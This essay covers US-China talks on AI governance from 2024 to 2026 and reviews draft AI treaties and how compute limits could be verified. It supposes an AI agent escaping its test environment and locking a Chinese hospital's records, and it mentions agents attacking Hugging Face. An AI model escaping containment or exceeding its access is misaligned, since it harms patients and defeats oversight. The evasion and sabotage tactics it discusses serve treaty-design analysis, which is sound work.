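In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, since no government benefits if a machine starts a nuclear war by mistake. An agreement like this can last without inspectors, much as the 1963 hotline did.

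In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. The White House had published an AI plan called *Winning the Race* three days earlier. According to a reporter's question to the Chinese foreign ministry, China had set up an international body for AI cooperation by September 2026. This was apparently the organisation Li had proposed.

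The reporter pointed out that China had long wanted broad rules, including ethical standards and guarantees of human control, while the United States wanted only to discuss safety and exchange warnings. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position, since the new dialogue looked more like the American idea. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He said that China would keep in contact with the United States, but that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for building a just and reasonable system of AI governance (Sputnik, 2026).

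China supports the UN partly on principle and partly because it is convenient. The General Assembly appointed its AI panel over American objections, and many of its members share China's resentment of technology controls. China has also looked for partners among America's allies. Its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement backing the UN's role in governing military AI and calling for continued talks on export controls, according to El Balad (2026). The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines China wants to buy.

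### Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In May, Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the two leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Around the same time, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were making "industrial-scale" efforts to steal US developers' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

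Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Officials had discussed AI beforehand during trade consultations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. After the summit each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes both:

| | United States | China |
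|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The governments agreed on almost everything except what to call the technology, but neither text specifies which incidents count. It is also unclear what either side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on that subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

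On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reported that both sides had confirmed the next exchange for 27 November. No other outlet is known to have given that date, and news coverage has not confirmed whether the exchange took place or was cancelled. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but a conversation between leaders does not replace a meeting of officials to work out how a channel would operate.

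### Three accounts of Shenzhen

The leaders met on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Trump, Bessent and Xinhua, China's state news agency, then described the results quite differently:

| | On joint rules | On people and military decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | He and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" | Nothing in the reported remarks |
| Bessent | Nothing beyond military use | People should always take part, and AI should not be autonomous in major military actions |
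| Xinhua | Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks | Xi said AI should always stay under human control, without mentioning the military |

Trump gave no details of the guardrails. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told a Fox News reporter both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Xinhua's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) says that Xi called on the two countries to ensure human control, but does not describe this as an agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. This understanding is therefore weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing, although it would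 cover far more weapons.

Even Bessent's account leaves the scope unclear. He first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Some warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human order, because the crew would react too slowly. His first standard would forbid this, but the second probably would not.

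TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide what counts as "major" and how much human involvement is enough, or to explain how anyone would check. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If one officer approves an operation in which AI picks 500 targets, a human is involved, but not in most of the decisions that kill people.

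Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. The United States presumably wants this too, since its defence secretary announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An inspector might be able to confirm that a system has an approval button, but not that officers have time to consider a recommendation before approving it.

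### An AI agent in a hospital

The incident channel is more promising, because each side has its own reasons to want warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, one of several specialists quoted by VOA, says it should cover incidents such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

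Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the patient records. The hospital cancels surgeries. Its technicians can see that the attack came from American servers, but they can't tell whether it was an accident, a crime or an act of the US government.

First, the US government has to find out that an American company caused the attack. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the company does not have to tell the federal government.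 The Chinese government could therefore know about the attack for two weeks before the US government learned that an American company was responsible. The company may not know either. OpenAI didn't know for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Next, the governments need a threshold for sending alerts without waiting for proof. If failing to send a needed warning does 20 times as much harm as sending a needless one, the United States should send an alert whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) that an American system is responsible. The threshold should be lower when the possible harm is greater, as with a hospital compared with an online shop. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

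The message also has to be believable, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would want to call it an accident. The company's engineers could help by listing the addresses the agent used and the accounts it took over, and by handing over the key that unlocks the records. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do this, because it would end the attack.

Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that the Americans would send such help after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. Once the help arrives and works, the officials should lower their probability of an attack from 50% to 10%. A reassuring call from a diplomat would change that probability much less.

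A communication channel also works only if the staff on each side answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A channel run and tested weekly by engineers from the two countries' AI safety institutions might be less likely to go unanswered than one between ministers, but the governments could still order the engineers not to answer.

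Finally, both sides have secrets. The American company would not want to explain how its agent escaped, because that could reveal how the model works or expose an unfixed software flaw, and both governments use such flaws for spying. The hospital would not want to send patient records or a map of its network. In most cases they could stop the attack by exchanging only network addresses, times and samples of harmful code. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Companies would also need some assurance that their reports would not reach competitors.

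The channel would be least useful if the agent ran on an open-weight model. If someone in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, the developer would have no record of the attack and no way to stop it. The Chinese government could truthfully reply that it knew nothing, and the US government might not believe it.

### Lead first, or cooperate now?

Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its laboratories are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models is wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But American developers do need capable models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

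A more ambitious version of this view treats a lead as a way to get a better agreement. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that democracies should secure the chip supply, build a lead, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stop competing. If overtaking the United States would be worth 10 to China, and China thinks it has a 40% chance of doing so, it should refuse any deal worth less than 4. If export controls cut that chance to 20%, a deal worth a little more than 2 would be enough.

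Using an American lead in AI to bring China to negotiations works only if China believes it is falling behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Export controls may also strengthen China's chip industry, reducing its chances of catching up now but improving them later. In that case the United States should negotiate soon, while its position is strongest. But supporters of a lead rarely say how large it has to be before talks begin. In 1946 the American government had a much bigger advantage in nuclear weapons than it has in AI today, and that advantage made officials less interested in a deal.

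Others would start now with dangers both countries want to avoid. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest step is for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. In the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is similar. It would give each side some evidence about the other's precautions, which matters in a stag hunt. Neither country would have to slow down, which is also the plan's limitation, because the two could exchange warnings and test methods for years while racing as fast as before.

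Many Chinese commentators argue that the United States cannot have both technology controls and cooperation on AI. China Daily (2026) argues in an editorial that the United States contradicts itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. It calls for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within limits, and it objects to politicizing technology. China Economic Net (2026) argues that technological barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone and leave less room for cooperation.

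There is some evidence that American export controls make it harder to cooperate with China on AI risks. Chinese officials used part of the Geneva meeting to complain about the restrictions. China also sometimes suspends talks on one danger to protest something else, as it did in July 2024 when it halted nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Allowing sales of the H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue also makes it harder for Washington to insist that the controls are purely about security.

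The events of November 2026 support the opposite view. Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, and its Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. Xi still met Trump two days later and called for more coordination on AI. Chinese officials did not mention the chip restrictions in their public account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 24 November China extended its own pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals used in chips to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, and that China still had many options.

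This patience may not last. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero's view that Beijing is relying on Trump to restrain the rest of his government. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University does not expect the competition to change, but wants to keep domestic politics from disrupting the relationship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the test is whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements that no longer need a president to settle every dispute. The AI dialogue has not reached that point, and on the American side it depends heavily on Bessent, who leads it and whose department helped write the chip rule.

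During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for four decades and still signed arms treaties with Moscow. Export controls are therefore probably compatible with an incident channel, which helps both sides even if they distrust each other. They are a much bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown, because China would have to believe that the United States was not simply trying to lock in its own lead, and every new restriction makes that less credible. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for mutual limits, but it would first need to decide whether keeping its lead matters more than getting an agreement.

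## Proposed AI treaties and how compliance could be checked

To limit AI by agreement, the United States and China would need a treaty text and a way to check each other's compliance. Researchers have drafted several such texts, though no government has adopted one. The drafts differ greatly in how much AI development they would stop, but most are based on the fact that training a frontier model requires a lot of chips.

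### Four designs

The most familiar design is modeled on the nuclear system. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that each country first regulate its own frontier developers, for example by requiring them to show that a large training run is acceptably safe before they start it. An International AI Agency would monitor whether countries met its standards, promote research, and share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards by denying advanced chips to any country the agency had not certified.

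The threat to withhold chips is believable because few companies make them. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But the threat works best on countries that could not build frontier AI anyway, and less well on China, which already does without the best American chips.

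*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, as well as research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre. The halt might last for decades, but people could keep using today's models, and developers could get exemptions for things like medical AI and self-driving cars.

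An Executive Council would run this treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Countries that stayed out of the treaty would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. A country that joined and broke the rules could be monitored more closely, lose its chips and face sanctions. If these measures failed, other countries in the treaty could disrupt its AI projects.

Governments could also do the most dangerous work together. Belfield describes a project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects, so that frontier training took place only in a few heavily guarded facilities. The partners could observe the work from inside the project, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted for uranium plants. This would end the race among the members. But Belfield puts agreements with adversaries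 last, after the allies have pooled their money and talent, and by then China might have concluded that it faced a much stronger opponent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence that needs no signed agreement. States are discouraged from aggressive bids for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds corrupting a rival's model and destroying its chip supply chain.

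| | What it restricts | Who joins | Who checks | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and chip bargain | Frontier training without adequate national rules | Countries that want advanced chips | National regulators, with an international agency above them | They lose chip imports |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then everyone else | Both governments and a joint technical body | Sanctions, then disruption of their projects |
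| Joint laboratory | Frontier training outside the project | The United States and its allies | The partners, from inside | They risk losing access to chips |
| Threatened sabotage | Bids for AI dominance | Nobody has to | Each country's intelligence services | Cyberattacks, then possibly bombing |

Sabotage is attractive because a government doesn't have to trust a rival whose data centre it can disable, but it does have to know what the data centre is for. Suppose a government thinks that losing to a rival's superintelligence would do it 100 units of harm, and that retaliation for an attack certain to stop the project would do it 20. It should attack if it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of success. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. If the true chance is 10% but the government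 estimates 30%, it starts a conflict over a project that would probably have failed. If the true chance is 40% but it estimates 13%, it doesn't attack, even though the true chance is above its threshold.

An attack can also make the next project harder to find. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the bombing in 2025, and a government that lost a data centre to bombing would probably build the next one underground.

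The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also allows for sabotage. They want members to gather their chips into declared sites, partly because other countries could disable the chips more easily there. Their last resort is therefore much the same kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues would threaten from the start.

### Why the drafts count operations

A treaty would ideally limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training the system, and afterwards it may be too late. The number of operations used in training (compute) is a poor substitute, but a developer knows it in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous.

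The proposals don't agree on where danger begins. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared four that set a limit, and found one ban starting at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. (The two proposals with the highest limits would require a licence from 10²⁵, the same level as the EU's threshold.)

MIRI's limit would forbid training some existing models again, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose the number as a buffer, because better algorithms will make future models trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable than today's. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

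### How large a site inspectors must find

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips ninety days if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That rate is about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit for comparing chips. At that rate, one chip would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴), or 2.5 × 10¹¹, seconds to finish the run, and ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.

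Koopmanschap and Barten assume roughly 1 kW of electricity per chip, for a total of 32 MW. Cooling could raise this to about 40 MW, roughly what 30,000 American homes use.

If better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the same 90-day training run would need 3,200 chips and 3.2 MW. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a tenfold gain would take just over two years. A developer evading a treaty could also use a smaller site by training for longer, since a run that lasts four times as long needs a quarter of the chips.

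| Operations needed | In 90 days | In 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 chips, 32 MW | 8,000 chips, 8 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 chips, 3.2 MW | 800 chips, 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 chips, 0.32 MW | 80 chips, 0.08 MW |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations currently needs well above 10 MW, but about a year of progress in algorithms would reduce that to about 10 MW. A developer evading the treaty could already stay below 10 MW by spreading the run over a year.

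The threshold is set there because of cooling. A 10 MW data centre fits in a fairly small building but needs a row of large cooling towers or similar equipment, which looks unusual from above. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW one fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centres in that study. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 chips, and perhaps one with 100,000, although that would be difficult.

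### Finding the chips

Inspectors would need satellites less if a registry recorded where every advanced chip was. The MIRI draft would give members 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and would require two weeks' notice before they moved any chips. Inspectors could use the registry to detect missing chips, as the IAEA uses its accounts to detect missing plutonium, but not to find out what the remaining chips are being used for.

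No international registry of AI chips exists, but Koopmanschap and Barten use a rough public version made by Epoch AI. Epoch has traced 78% of about 20 million AI chips to the company that owns them, but only 15% to a particular facility. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for about thirty runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, though the chips probably belong to many different owners.

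New chips would be much easier to track than existing ones. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. This needs political agreement more than new technology, and China would have to agree to admit inspectors to its own chip factories. The only hidden chips would then be those hidden before the treaty began, and most chips wear out or become obsolete within several years.

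Better algorithms would make the surviving chips in a hidden stock more useful. If a fifth of the chips failed each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the stock's effective training compute would still grow by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.8 × 3).

Electricity records can also help find chips, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check. Smaller ones are harder to pick out, since 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW and millions of ordinary businesses use that much too. The records already exist, but foreign inspectors could see them only if utilities or the government handed them over. A cheating government could withhold them or build its own power station.

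### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately, because the visits require permission but no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. These visits would confirm that a declared site had the chips its owner claimed, but would not show what the chips were being used for.

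Inspectors could check whether a site has carried out a run above a treaty's threshold by requiring the owner to account for the chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000. If the owner can prove what the chips were doing for at least 68% of the time, too little is left for such a run. Ruling out a run of 10²⁴ operations requires accounting for about 97% of the time, so a lower threshold makes checking harder even at known sites.

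The owner of AI computing hardware could prove compliance with a treaty by declaring each computing job and letting inspectors rerun a random sample. But the jobs contain trade secrets, so the two sides would need a computer that neither could use to spy on the other, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose three technical checks that could support each other. Security features inside the chips could log the chips' work. Devices on the cables between chips could compare the data passing through them with the owner's declaration, and sensors could check whether power use matched it. Some chips already have suitable security features, but a government with enough money and physical access could probably defeat these features. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified,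 but they expect that violators could get around all three checks until engineers have done much more work.

How long that would take is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues relied on an estimate of two to five years for built-in features that could resist a capable state, and they had seen no significant progress since that estimate was first made.

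A cruder method, which may be ready sooner, would limit data transfer between groups of chips, since training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than using one to answer questions. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but connect each group to the outside through a slow link. The chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

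If no check is good enough, the inspectors can insist that the owner switch off the chips, which is easy to verify but very expensive for the owner.

### People who might talk

The other three checks that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. All three could start now and can reveal things that no sensor would, such as a hidden site or a false declaration. The MIRI draft would give informants and their families asylum and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak.

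Inspectors would need tips about where to look, because the draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. If one of 200 suspicious buildings contained an illegal cluster, 20 random visits would have a 10% chance of finding it. With 2,000 buildings, the chance would be 1%.

If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will report it that year is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. But this assumes that people decide independently, and a government would choose loyal or frightened staff, who would be less likely to report it. The Soviet biological weapons programme was large, yet it stayed mostly hidden until one director defected.

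### Ways around a treaty

A violator could split a large training run across several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each could together complete the 10²⁶ run in 90 days if the connections between them were good enough, and none would draw much more than 3 MW. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for suspicious buildings. Limiting the speed of connections between sites would also help, but only at sites that inspectors knew about. The remaining danger is unregistered chips, and finding them at small sites would require better detection methods than any published so far.

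Small, efficient models are a harder problem. By the figures above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 320 chips for 90 days. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, within three years 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 90 days. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to register a cluster of that size.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research itself, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Such monitoring might detect a large project, but probably not a few people with a good idea and ordinary computers. A single good idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate Scher and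 colleagues cite.

Secret AI research will become harder to detect as AI takes over more of the work, which is already happening at Anthropic. A secret project will need fewer people, so there will be fewer to interview or to blow the whistle. New technology could help check what AI systems are researching, but no known method would make a worldwide research ban fully verifiable.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the ban on training, because the developer has already trained the model. The MIRI draft would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, which 32 chips could perform in 90 days. Preventing the theft would be much better. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies. At the third, a company could probably stop criminal gangs but not a leading intelligence service. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached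 that level. Better security needs money and new technology, but companies can start on it without a treaty.

Scher and colleagues would also stop development before anyone has a model worth stealing to speed up AI research. Their draft mostly does not restrict the use of existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. Anthropic's experience since then suggests this is no longer a safe assumption. A treaty signed now would probably need a way to check what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting training.

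### When a state refuses

No technology can force a government to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a presumed violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. That would settle what other countries should conclude from a refusal, but not how they should respond. North Korea shows how long a government can keep refusing.

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council must unanimously approve any surprise inspection, so China and the United States, the two most important members, could each block inspections on their own territory. Once the council approves an inspection, the country concerned has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The treaty could instead adopt the chemical weapons treaty's rule, under which only a three-quarters vote can stop an inspection, although that rule would make little sense until the council had more than two members.

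Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies instead on each government watching the other with its own satellites and spies, and it forbids members to interfere with this. This is realistic for two countries that would not trust an international body anyway, but it helps other countries much less, because most have no such satellites.

### Who controls the inspectors

A body that could stop anyone from building superintelligence would itself be very powerful. The MIRI draft would allow inspectors to fit chips with a remote off switch, which the Executive Council could use when it can't verify what the chips are doing. The United States and China would both have to agree before the switch is used, which protects them from each other but doesn't protect a third country from both of them. Hatz reports a similar criticism, that plans to leave control of chips to a club of advanced countries could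 deepen the inequality between those countries and the rest.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close. To someone who thinks it is fifty years away, the treaty would give two governments the power to watch researchers and switch off computers now, to prevent something that may not happen in that person's lifetime.

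Some protections need only political agreement. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Adding countries to the Executive Council would spread its power more widely, but each new member would have a veto. Scher and colleagues want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly.

Baker and colleagues would also limit inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would leave universities and small companies alone. That protection would weaken as algorithms improved, because the treaty would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong. Their ban on research is partly meant to avoid the need for such monitoring, so a government that rejected the ban to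 protect scientists' freedom might later have to choose between inspecting people's homes and giving up the treaty.
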